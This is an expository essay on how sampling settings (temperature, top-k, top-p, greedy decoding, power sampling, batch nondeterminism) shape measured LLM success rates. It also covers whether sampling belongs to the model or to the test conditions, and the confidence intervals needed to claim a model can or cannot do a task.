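Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 24 at T = 1. It states a product straight away 55% of the time and splits the problem into parts 45% of the time. If it states a product, it gives 398 with probability 0.3, and 408 or one of six other numbers with probability 0.1 each. If it splits the problem, it reaches 408 with probability 0.7 and 418 with probability 0.3. The total probability of 408 is 0.55 × 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.37, while that of 398 is 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.165. A majority vote over many samples would therefore return 408. Greedy decoding would always return 398, because stating a product is the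 more probable opening and 398 is the most probable product.

Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens at a single step, but it can change the ranking of the final answers. If we treat the opening and the result as one choice each, then at T = 0.25 the model gives 398 in about 64% of its replies and 408 in about 31%, so a vote would return 398, which is wrong. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) makes the related point that more varied sampling can make a vote worse by lowering the correct answer's rank.

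Temperature could instead apply to whole replies, a distinction Jeong (2026) draws in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* In the example, the most probable whole reply splits the problem and reaches 408, with probability 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.315, so lowering this temperature would favour the right answer. But the most probable whole reply can be wrong. The method in *Sampling via Decision-Flow* (2026) favours reasoning paths that are probable as a whole, and a small mathematics model became less accurate on difficult science questions when this preference was too strong.

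Low temperatures tend to work better on tasks with many small steps. Suppose a reply needs 50 correct tokens in a row, and each has a probability of 0.98 at T = 1, with only one alternative. The reply succeeds 36% of the time at T = 1, 98% of the time at T = 0.5 and always with greedy decoding. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Phi-4, a Microsoft model, on a test of whether nested expressions stay intact when converted to another written form and back. Accuracy fell from 35.7% at temperature zero to 30.7% at 0.4 and 13.9% at 1. For expressions five levels deep it fell from 34.6% to 12.7%, while for those two levels deep it stayed between 53% and 63%.

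Greedy decoding can also do much worse than sampling. *Scrouting* (2026) tested a model that searches a collection of code for the files a programmer needs. Over 450 tasks, it found the right files at a rate of 0.11 with greedy decoding and 0.31 with a single sample at T = 0.9. The model returned a result on only 21% of tasks with greedy decoding and on 72% with sampling. The results it returned were somewhat better with greedy decoding, but there were too few to make up the difference. One possible explanation is that continuing to search was usually slightly more probable than stopping to report, so greedy decoding almost always continued.

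Greedy decoding can also leave a model stuck in a loop, repeating the same text until it runs out of space. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared settings for a version of Qwen3-32B compressed to two bits per parameter. Moving from greedy decoding to T = 0.6 raised accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0% and cut the share of looping replies from 28.8% to 18.0%. The same change didn't help the compressed 8B version, which looped in almost every reply and whose accuracy stayed at 16–17%. Sampling can get a model out of a loop, but only if a better continuation still has a reasonable probability.

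### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Engineers often combine temperature with a rule that discards unlikely tokens before sampling and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Three such rules are common. The k and p in their names are unrelated to the k in pass@k and the success rate p.

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
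- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a given fraction of the top token's.

Suppose five tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. Top-k with k = 2 keeps the first two. Top-p with p = 0.9 keeps four, because the first three add up to only 0.85. Min-p with a fraction of 0.25 keeps three, because the cut-off is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. If the right token is the one with probability 0.1, top-p raises its chance from 10% to about 10.5% (0.1/0.95), while the other two rules remove it.

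A sampling rule such as top-k can exclude a token that every correct reply needs. The success rate is then exactly zero, however many samples are drawn. Temperature alone can't cause this at any setting above zero. So a tester learns less about the model from 10,000 wrong replies under top-k than from 10,000 wrong replies without it.

These rules also interact with temperature. If the software applies temperature first, a high temperature flattens the probabilities, so top-p keeps many more tokens to reach its total. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) reports that under top-p, the accuracy of LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct on a set of algebra questions fell from 74% at T = 1 to zero at T = 10. The paper's own rule, which does not depend on temperature in this way, kept accuracy at 73.6%. People rarely run a model at T = 10, but the result shows that temperature alone doesn't describe a tester's settings.

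### Why average scores barely move

Early experiments suggested that temperature has little effect on problem solving. In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, 100 multiple-choice questions from ten standard tests. They drew ten answers to each question at every temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and no model's accuracy changed significantly. They also tested GPT-3.5 on a larger set of 1,000 questions, where differences at least as large as those they found would arise about 40% of the time if temperature had no effect. Above T = 1, GPT-3.5's text soon became incoherent, and its accuracy reached zero at about 1.6. They recommended temperature zero for solving problems because it makes results easier to repeat without reducing accuracy.

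In the same data, success rates on individual problems differed significantly between temperatures on two of the ten tests, mainly because a model at temperature zero got each problem either always right or always wrong. The averages stayed similar because gains on some problems offset losses on others.

In the three-token example, this cancelling can be complete. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.4 on a third of the questions, where the two wrong tokens have 0.3 each, and a probability of 0.3 on the other two thirds, where the wrong tokens have 0.4 and 0.3. The average success rate is exactly one third at every temperature, because it equals a third of the sum of the three tokens' probabilities, which is always 1. At temperature zero the model answers the same third of the questions correctly every time and the rest incorrectly. At T = 1 it answers each question correctly 30%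 or 40% of the time, so at least one of ten samples is correct on about 98% of questions, compared with 33% at temperature zero.

Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, looked for such effects with far more samples, drawing 1,024 per question at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2. They tested four Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 8B parameters, on mathematics, programming and social reasoning. For Qwen3-4B, average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature, as Renze and Guven had found, but pass@1,024 varied with temperature. Across the four models, counting a question as solved if any temperature produced a solution raised the score by an average of 7.3 points over T = 0.6 alone.

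Some of that gain comes from drawing about twelve times as many samples. To check, Wu and colleagues drew 13,312 samples per question from Qwen3-4B at a single temperature on the 2025 AIME competition. After they used GPT-5 to reject correct answers with invalid reasoning, this solved no more problems than 1,024 samples, whereas spreading the samples over several temperatures solved two more of the 30 problems, a gain of 6.67 percentage points.

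They conclude that some hard questions are solvable at one temperature and not at another. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the average hides differences. On a problem about counting the zeros of a function, for example, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 2 of 1,024 samples at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. If its success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, it would still have about a 14% chance of no successes at T = 0.9. With many questions and a dozen temperatures, some gaps like this will appear by chance.

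*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured how the success rate on each question changes with temperature. The study used two Qwen3 models, Mistral 7B and GPT-OSS 20B, and typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. If greedy decoding got it right, the success rate started at 1 and fell as the temperature rose. If greedy decoding got it wrong, the success rate started at 0, rose to a single peak and then fell.

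The success rate can rise and then fall with temperature even when success depends on a single token. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.3 at T = 1, one wrong token has 0.4, and thirty other wrong tokens have 0.01 each. The success rate is 0% at T = 0, 5% at T = 0.1, 37% at T = 0.6, 30% at T = 1 and 13% at T = 2. A little randomness lets the model sometimes choose the right token over the most likely wrong one, but too much gives the thirty unlikely tokens a large share of the draws.

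Orly and colleagues also measured the range of temperatures at which the success rate is at least half its best value. As questions got harder, this range narrowed and fewer questions could share one temperature, but both changes were gradual. So a model can usually solve a hard question at a range of temperatures, not just one.

### The best temperature for k attempts

For a single question, the best temperature doesn't depend on the number of attempts. The chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) always rises with p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so the temperature with the highest p also has the highest pass@k. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) makes this observation and finds that the best temperature is higher for harder problems.

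For a set of questions, the best temperature can change with k. Jeong cites results for Codex, in which the best temperature was about 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. He explains how this can happen with a test in which half the problems are easy and half are hard, and the success rates are

easy: 0.60 − 0.30T

hard: 0.25 + 0.15T.

With one attempt per problem, raising the temperature loses more on the easy problems than it gains on the hard ones, so the best temperature is 0. With ten attempts, the model will solve almost all the easy problems even if its success rate on them drops to 0.4 per attempt, so the gain on the hard problems matters more and the best temperature rises to 0.67. The best temperature is 0.32 for three attempts and 0.54 for five.

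The best temperature can also fall as k grows. In Jeong's second example, a fifth of the problems are easy, with a success rate of 0.7 − 0.6T, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 0.2 + 0.6T. The best temperature is 1 for one attempt, 0.72 for three, and approaches 0.42 as attempts increase. At high temperatures the "easy" problems become the harder ones, and with more attempts it becomes worth lowering the temperature to solve more of them. Jeong proves that the best temperature never falls with k if, among other conditions, raising the temperature always helps low-success problems proportionally more. He ran no models, so experiments are needed to find out whether real tests meet this condition.

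Orly and colleagues explain that when a model gets k attempts at each question, temperature matters mainly for questions with success rates of roughly 1/k. With ten attempts, for example, a model almost always solves a question with a success rate of 0.9 and almost never solves one with a rate of 0.0001, whatever the temperature. The researchers found that the best possible mixture of temperatures beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k, but that most of this advantage disappeared if they chose a single temperature to suit k.

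Splitting a fixed number of attempts between two temperatures leaves fewer attempts at each. Suppose two hard questions have different best temperatures, and each of these temperatures gives a small success rate P on its own question and a rate near zero on the other. A temperature in between gives a rate Q on both. With k attempts per question, spending half at each best temperature yields about kP/2 successes per question, while spending all of them at the temperature in between yields about kQ. Splitting is therefore better only if P is more than twice Q.

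*Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) found that the best temperature for majority voting varies with the model and the number of samples, and that models whose training data closely resemble the task tend to do best at higher temperatures. *CarBoN* (2025) tested a small Llama model on mathematics at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.6. Extra samples helped little at very low temperatures because they were nearly all alike, and accuracy dropped sharply at 1.6.

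Sampling settings affect the dispute over whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve. Wu and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had further reinforcement learning, on the 2025 AIME. With 128 samples at one temperature, the original model solved slightly fewer problems than the trained one. With 128 samples at each of many temperatures from 0 to 1.4, it matched the trained model, and each failed on three problems. But they ran the trained model only at a temperature of 1.4, so the original had many more attempts. The result shows that testing at one temperature understated what the original model could solve, and the same may be true of the trained model.

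### Why temperature zero still varies

Replies to the same prompt sometimes differ even at temperature zero, which should make them identical. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with temperature zero and a fixed seed. Accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between a model's best and worst runs. On college mathematics, GPT-4o answered 44% of the questions correctly in all ten runs and 88% correctly in at least one. So even at temperature zero, a model that can answer a question may not usually or always answer it correctly.

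The variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the problem to batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up long sums. A model's scores for one user's prompt can therefore change slightly depending on how busy the server is.

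A tiny change in the scores matters only when two tokens are almost tied, but a long reply has many places where that can happen. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The first 102 tokens were always the same. At the next token, the replies split: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size did not affect the results, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten calculations took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) confirms that batch size is the cause and describes a similar mode for SGLang. Fixing the seed does not remove the variation, because greedy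 decoding uses no random numbers.

How much results vary between repeated runs depends on the task. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) found that greedy replies differed in wording about 1% to 7% of the time, but that a language model judged more than 99% equivalent. *M-GATE* (2026), a study of grammar and translation in many languages, cites evidence that accuracy shifts by a few points between repeated runs, and most for reasoning models, because an early difference can grow over a long chain of reasoning. One greedy run is therefore weak evidence that a model always or never solves a problem that takes pages of reasoning.

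### Which models let users set the temperature

Users can no longer set the temperature of many leading models. In a study from May, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) requested greedy decoding from 205 models and found that 33 offered no control over temperature. These were 27 of OpenAI's reasoning and GPT-5 models, five models from Anthropic and one from Google. Some returned an error, but others accepted the setting and ignored it, so a tester could wrongly believe she had used greedy decoding.

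Anthropic removed the sampling settings in stages. In August 2025, its *Release Notes* told users of Claude Opus 4.1 to set either temperature or top-p but not both, and Anthropic later repeated the instruction for Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, reports that temperature, top-p and top-k have no effect from Claude Opus 4.7 onward. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same change for Claude Sonnet 5.

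OpenAI's rules for setting temperature and top-p depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user who set GPT-5 nano's temperature to 0.1 got an error message that the model supported only the default value of 1. A table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, shows that GPT-5.2 accepts both settings when the user turns reasoning off. According to the reseller EvoLink, GPT-6 Astra does not let users turn reasoning off, so if the rule still holds, they cannot set its temperature.

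People who run an open model such as Qwen3 or GPT-OSS on their own computers can still choose every setting. This makes fair comparisons difficult, because a tester can tune an open model's temperature to the number of attempts but has to use a closed model as the company supplies it. Tables of results can also mislead. For example, *M-GATE* lists some reasoning models under temperature zero, marked with an asterisk, although they ran at their default temperature.

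The company's temperature setting is the one that matters to someone who only wants to know how often a closed model will be right for its users. But since she cannot change the temperature, she cannot find out whether the right answer was almost as likely as the wrong one or was never likely.

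## Is the sampling method part of the model or part of the test conditions?

When the right token is the most probable one but has a probability of only 0.4, a model answers correctly every time with greedy decoding but only 40% of the time at temperature 1. If "can" requires success more than half the time, whether the model can answer the question depends on what we count as the model.

If the sampling method is part of the model, changing the temperature produces a different model with its own abilities, so the model with greedy decoding can answer and the one at temperature 1 can't. If the sampling method is a test condition, there is only one model, and greedy decoding brings out its abilities better than temperature 1 does. People who hold these views can agree on every success rate but disagree about what a failure shows. On the first view, failure at temperature 1 shows that the model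 at temperature 1 can't answer, while on the second, the same model might still be able to answer under other conditions.

### The core function

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, treat the sampling method as part of the test conditions. They compare a model to Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. The lighting in the room isn't part of Kevin, and if he makes mistakes in the dark, we don't conclude that he can't recognise a forgery. They identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. They count the temperature, the sampling rule, the seed and any instructions the company adds to the prompt as background conditions. They also count the software that splits text into tokens, since researchers have improved a model's results on abstract puzzles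 by splitting the text differently.

Their main reason for treating the sampling method as part of the test conditions is that testers vary it, along with the prompt format, and still take themselves to be testing one model. One could object that the core function never answers anything, since it only returns scores, which other software has to turn into text before anyone can mark the answer. But Kevin also needs some lighting to sort vases, and we still say that the ability is his. Because the probabilities change smoothly with temperature, we can also learn a lot about the success rate at 0.7 from the success rate at 0.6. The obvious explanation is that both settings use the same core function.

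Harding and Sharadin think the boundary between a model and its test conditions is largely a matter of convention. They suggest counting a feature as part of the model to the extent that it stays fixed across all evaluations of that model.

This rule has odd results for a model offered only at a fixed temperature, such as GPT-5 nano. The temperature is part of the model for outside testers, who can't vary it, but a test condition for OpenAI's own engineers, who presumably can. If OpenAI published the parameters, people would start testing the model at other temperatures, and the temperature would stop being part of the model even though the parameters hadn't changed. The rule also makes comparisons awkward, because temperature would be a test condition for Claude Opus 4.1, which let users set it, but part of Claude Opus 4.7, which does not.

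Harding and Sharadin also make a distinction that handles these cases better. A model's generic ability is what it can do under suitable conditions. Its deployment-specific ability is what it can do when a tester holds fixed everything that users can't change. In their example, a model behind a filter that blocks every harmful reply keeps its generic ability to write such replies but lacks the deployment-specific one, much as a glass in packing material stays fragile. A fixed temperature can hide a generic ability in the same way. We can say "the model can answer this, but not as the company offers it" without deciding whether there are one or two models.

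### If any setting will do

According to Harding and Sharadin, most people who test models assume that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some background conditions. This view deals well with bad sampling settings, because it implies that an extremely high temperature can only hide ability, so failure there is no evidence that the model can't do the task. If temperature were instead part of the model, the strongest and weakest models would become almost the same model at very high temperatures, where every model approaches UNIFORM, the program that picks tokens at random.

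The view is too generous in other cases. Suppose a model has almost no idea which of three options is right and gives them probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. With greedy decoding it picks the first option every time, so if that option is right, the model reliably answers this question correctly in that setting. Harding and Sharadin avoid this problem by requiring success across many questions under the same conditions. On questions like this one, greedy decoding would be right only about a third of the time.

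Seeds cause a similar problem. Suppose the success rate is 0.4 on each of five prompts. Each seed has about a 1% chance of producing five correct answers, so a tester who tries 300 seeds has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. With that seed, the model succeeds on all five prompts every time. It would be strange to say that the seed had brought out an ability, so testers should average over seeds rather than choose the best one.

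If the software keeps drawing replies until a checking program confirms that one is correct, even UNIFORM can multiply 17 by 24. If "408" is one of 50,000 tokens and each reply is one token long, 150,000 replies will include it about 95% of the time, and the checker will pick it out.

Harding and Sharadin rule out success for the wrong reasons by changing the question. But UNIFORM with a checker passes this test, since its final answer changes when the tester changes the numbers and stays the same when she writes "times" for "×". They also suggest that very complex software around a model can amount to a new model, but complexity seems to be the wrong criterion. A program that checks a multiplication takes one line of code, while some elaborate sampling methods use only the model's own probabilities.

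### Reasoning that greedy decoding misses

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, tested one such method. They gave models questions without asking them to show their working. With greedy decoding, the models usually answered immediately. Wang and Zhou instead generated ten replies per question by starting from each of the ten most probable first tokens and continuing greedily.

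One question was about the total price of 16 glasses that cost $5 each, except that every second glass cost 60% of that price. With greedy decoding, PaLM-2 Large, a Google model, answered $60. The reply that began with the tenth most probable token included the working and the correct answer, $64.

To choose among the ten replies, Wang and Zhou measured the model's confidence in each final answer. For each token of the answer, they took the difference in probability between that token and the next most likely one, then averaged the differences. The average was 0.994 for $64 and below 0.06 for the replies they list that gave $60, so this method picks the right answer here, while a majority vote would have picked the wrong one.

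On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, the method raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy from 34.8% with greedy decoding to 63.2%. The table shows results for Mistral-7B, a smaller open model, with several sampling methods.

| Sampling method | Mistral-7B on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Top-k (k = 10) | 4.9% |
| Top-p (p = 0.9) | 6.4% |
| Beam search, which keeps the ten most probable partial replies at each step | 6.7% |
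| Temperature 0.7 | 7.5% |
| Greedy decoding | 9.9% |
| Majority vote over ten samples | 12.9% |
| Ten first tokens, choosing by confidence | 25.1% |

Ordinary sampling did badly because the first token nearly always led straight to an answer. The method that solved a quarter of the problems used no checker and no further knowledge of arithmetic, so it is reasonable to credit Mistral-7B with the extra solutions. A tester who tried only the first five methods might have concluded that the model could solve at most a tenth of the problems.

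Prompting for step-by-step reasoning also brought out the ability. With this prompt, PaLM-2 Large scored 75.1%, which was better than with the ten first tokens, while Mistral-7B scored 17.5%, which was worse. So the best conditions for one model may not be the best for another.

The gains shrank as the tasks became harder. On questions about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, PaLM-2 Large's accuracy rose from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four, which is close to guessing. Wang and Zhou found that the model could usually produce correct reasoning of one or two steps but struggled with three or more. On harder arithmetic, its accuracy improved only when they tried more first tokens, so a failure with ten first tokens doesn't show that the model can't produce correct reasoning.

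### Sharpening whole replies

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) asked whether better sampling from a base model could match the gains from reinforcement learning. Instead of sharpening the probabilities of single tokens, as a low temperature does, they sharpen the probabilities of whole replies by raising each probability to a power α and rescaling. They call the result the power distribution.

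The sampling method can change the success rate a lot. In the earlier example, greedy decoding gets 17 × 24 wrong. At a temperature of 0.25, which raises each token's probability to the fourth power, the model answers 408 in about 31% of its replies. If we instead raise the probability of each whole reply to the fourth power, it answers 408 about 90% of the time.

Nobody can calculate the power distribution exactly, because that would require a sum over every possible reply. Karan and Du approximate it by writing a reply in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, the software picks a random point in the reply so far, rewrites everything after it, and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions to decide whether to keep the new one. It does this ten times per block. The method doesn't check whether replies are correct, and on mathematics problems it generates about nine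 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

The table compares the methods on 500 problems from MATH and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Karan and Du set α to 4, so the matching temperature is 0.25.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
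| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH by 25 points, but a low temperature alone accounts for 19 of them. The reinforcement learning it was compared with used mathematics problems. That training hardly helped Phi-3.5-mini on MATH and made it worse at programming, so it was a weak baseline for power sampling on that model.

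Other researchers soon made the method faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gains with less than a tenth of the delay. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that ran 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, doubt that these methods work for the reason their inventors give. They found that, with a realistic amount of computation, the samplers don't come close to the power distribution and instead search for replies to which the model assigns high probability. A much simpler method did nearly as well. It generates 16 replies at a low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, it scored 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for a low temperature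 alone.

When Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the power distribution more closely, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into replies that were too short. A short reply is often more probable than a long one because it has fewer token probabilities to multiply together. An exact sampler might therefore have brought out less of this model's ability than the inexact ones did. The criticism undermines the theory behind power sampling, but it doesn't suggest that the correct answers came from outside the model, because the simpler method also relies on the model's own probabilities.

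Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, independently tested power sampling on three base models. On MATH it beat ordinary sampling by 2.35 to 3.50 points, though their ordinary sampling used a temperature of 0.6, which already gives some of the benefit of sharpening. On the harder AIME competition they found no consistent gain. Qwen3-4B scored 9.58% on the 2024 problems with power sampling and 16.67% with greedy decoding, and the two were almost equal on the 2025 problems. With power sampling, the share of AIME replies that never reached a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

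Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) say in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* that strong sharpening can trap a sampler in reasoning that is plausible but wrong. They run samplers with different strengths of sharpening side by side, let them exchange replies, and report better results than reinforcement learning gives. So the poor AIME results are evidence against one version of power sampling, and weaker evidence about what the base models can do.

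### As deployed, best found or averaged

If the sampling method is a test condition, a tester still has to choose one. She could report the success rate with the settings that users will get, with the best settings anyone has found, or averaged over many settings. If a company offered Mistral-7B at temperature 0.7, the rate users would get on GSM8K would be 7.5%. The best of the seven methods in the table gives 25.1%, and the average of the seven is 10.5%.

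The deployed settings are the right choice for someone who will use the product as it comes. But anyone who downloads an open model can change the sampling method, so those settings are a poor basis for judging what the model might do in other people's hands.

Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing models at their best settings, found separately for each model. HELM, a framework for testing models, instead uses the same prompts for all of them. Shared prompts can still be unfair because they may suit one model better than another, as a request for step-by-step reasoning suited PaLM-2 Large better than Mistral-7B. As with the best prompt, the best score found is only a lower limit on what a model can do. Testers should choose settings using different questions from those used for the reported scores. Karan and Du compared values of α on MATH, which is also one of their main tests, but this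 probably gave them only a small advantage because accuracy changed little once α was above 2.

An average over sampling methods, like an average over prompts, depends on which settings the tester includes. Leaving out the three weakest methods in the table raises the average for Mistral-7B from 10.5% to 13.9%. Few people choose a sampling method at random, so it is hard to say what either figure predicts. An average over seeds is easier to interpret, because users normally do get a random seed.

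### Information about the particular problem

The best settings seem the right choice for finding out what a model can do, but only if some test rules out the checker that let UNIFORM multiply. One test is whether the setting brings in outside information about the particular problem. A sampling procedure may use the model's own outputs and probabilities for the problem. If it uses anything else that depends on the problem, some of the credit for a correct answer belongs to that source.

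| Procedure | Outside information about the particular problem |
|---|---|
| One temperature for every problem | none |
| Majority vote | none |
| Ten first tokens, choosing by confidence | none |
| Power sampling | none |
| The best temperature for each problem, chosen with an answer key | which temperature works |
| Drawing replies until a checker accepts one | which replies are wrong |
| Starting the reply with the first token of the right answer | part of the answer |

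The last procedure in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests whether a model that fails to recall an answer can recall it when given a cue. That is a sensible way to study memory, but a success shows only that the model can answer with a cue.

Choosing a temperature for each problem can raise a model's score even though temperature itself carries no information. Suppose one setting makes a model always answer A, another always B, a third always C and a fourth always D. Picking the best setting for each question gives a perfect score on any four-option test, while picking one setting for the whole test gives about 25%. Wu and colleagues did something milder when they counted a question as solved if any temperature produced a solution.

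Two experiments by Zhang and colleagues show why the amount of help a model gets is a poor guide to whether it deserves credit for a solution. They compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, which began its replies with the word "Alright". On 120 AIME problems, the base model succeeded in 10.00% of attempts and the trained version in 19.32%. When the researchers made the base model begin every reply with "Alright", its success rate rose to 13.23%, about a third of the way to the trained version's rate. The word is the same for every problem, so the base model deserves the credit for the extra solutions.

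In the other experiment, both models read each problem, and the software used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models preferred different ones. This affected only about 4% of tokens but raised the success rate to 18.44%. The trained model chose those tokens after reading the problem, so 18.44% is the success rate of the two models together, even though the base model wrote about 96% of the text.

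We can calculate an upper limit on how much some kinds of help raise the success rate. If a checker picks the best of k replies, the chance of success is at most k times the success rate of a single reply. With 1,000 replies, a checker could turn a one-in-a-thousand guess at a three-digit number into a likely success, but it could raise a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a valid proof to at most one in a billion. If every correct reply begins with a token that the model chooses 10% of the time, supplying that token multiplies the success rate by ten, for example from 5% to 50%.

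A tester can also run the procedure with UNIFORM in place of the model. UNIFORM stays random at any temperature, and a majority vote doesn't improve its answers. If UNIFORM starts to succeed, as it does with a checker and enough attempts, the success comes from the procedure. A procedure that doesn't make UNIFORM succeed may still supply much of what a better model lacks.

The test also allows help that applies to every problem of the same kind. Suppose the software begins each reply with the general steps of long multiplication. These steps contain no information about 17 × 24, but a model that had never learned to multiply might succeed by following them. Wang and Zhou noticed something similar with artificial tasks, where the model often copied a method from worked examples in the prompt. It is more accurate to say that such a model can multiply when it has the instructions, as we would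 say of a person who needs them in front of her.

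## How many samples are needed to say that a model can or cannot do a task?

Once a tester has fixed the model, the prompt and the sampling method, there is a single success rate p, which she can only estimate from the attempts she makes. If three of ten attempts succeed, her best single estimate of p is 30%, but the true rate could be far from that.

### Three successes in ten

A confidence interval gives a range of success rates that fit the results. One standard version, the Clopper-Pearson interval, leaves out rates that would make the results too surprising. If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, its 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. At a true rate of 6.7%, three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at 65%, three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

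If "can" means "usually does", a model with a success rate of 0.6 can do the task and one with a success rate of 0.1 can't. Three successes in ten samples are compatible with both rates. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes roughly four times as many samples.

| Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 27% to 33% |

Many testers use a simpler formula based on the normal curve, which gives 2% to 58% for three successes in ten attempts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that it works badly on small tests. If every attempt fails, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the true rate were certain to be zero. In their simulations with 100 results per test, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They prefer the Wilson interval, which gives 11% to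 60% for the same three successes in ten, and consider Clopper-Pearson wider than necessary.

### No successes at all

If a model fails all n attempts, the lower limit on its success rate is zero, so only the upper limit matters. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is the success rate p at which the chance of n failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 5%. This limit is 26% after ten failures, 10% after thirty and 3% after a hundred, and is roughly 3/n in general.

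A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt has about an 11% chance of failing every run of a ten-run test, like those of the UK AI Security Institute. Yet it will almost certainly succeed at least once in a hundred attempts. If it fails all ten runs, concluding that it cannot do the task would badly mislead someone who plans to try a hundred times.

A claim that a model cannot do a task needs a threshold, such as "its success rate is below 10%", and enough failed attempts to support it.

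| Claim about the success rate | Failures in a row needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| below 50% | 5 |
| below 20% | 14 |
| below 10% | 29 |
| below 1% | 299 |
| below 0.1% | 2,995 |

The right threshold for saying that a model cannot do a task depends on how many attempts users will make. Ten failures in a row are still consistent with a success rate of 26%, and at that rate, ten more attempts would include at least one success 95% of the time. To claim with 95% confidence that a user with B attempts has less than a 10% chance of any success, a tester needs about 28 × B failures in a row. For ten attempts, that means 285 failures.

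The calculation is harder for tasks with several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) studies tests in which an agent starts from a prepared state at each milestone of a dangerous task and fails every time. Suppose the agent fails ten times at each of four milestones. How much this shows depends on how far a failure sets the agent back in real use. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. We can then say with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the same results support that claim for only ten attempts.

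These figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test doesn't check this assumption. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of starting with a good plan, and passes every milestone if it does and none if it doesn't. Its chance of passing two milestones is then 10%, but multiplying the two rates gives 1%.

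### More samples or more prompts

A tester can learn little about a whole task from the single-prompt intervals. Suppose model A always succeeds on 60% of prompts and always fails on the rest. She gives it ten prompts 100 times each, and it gets six of them right every time. If she treats the 1,000 answers as independent, the standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically falls from the truth, is 1.5 percentage points. But she has tested only ten prompts, so the standard error of her estimate for prompts in general is about 15 points.

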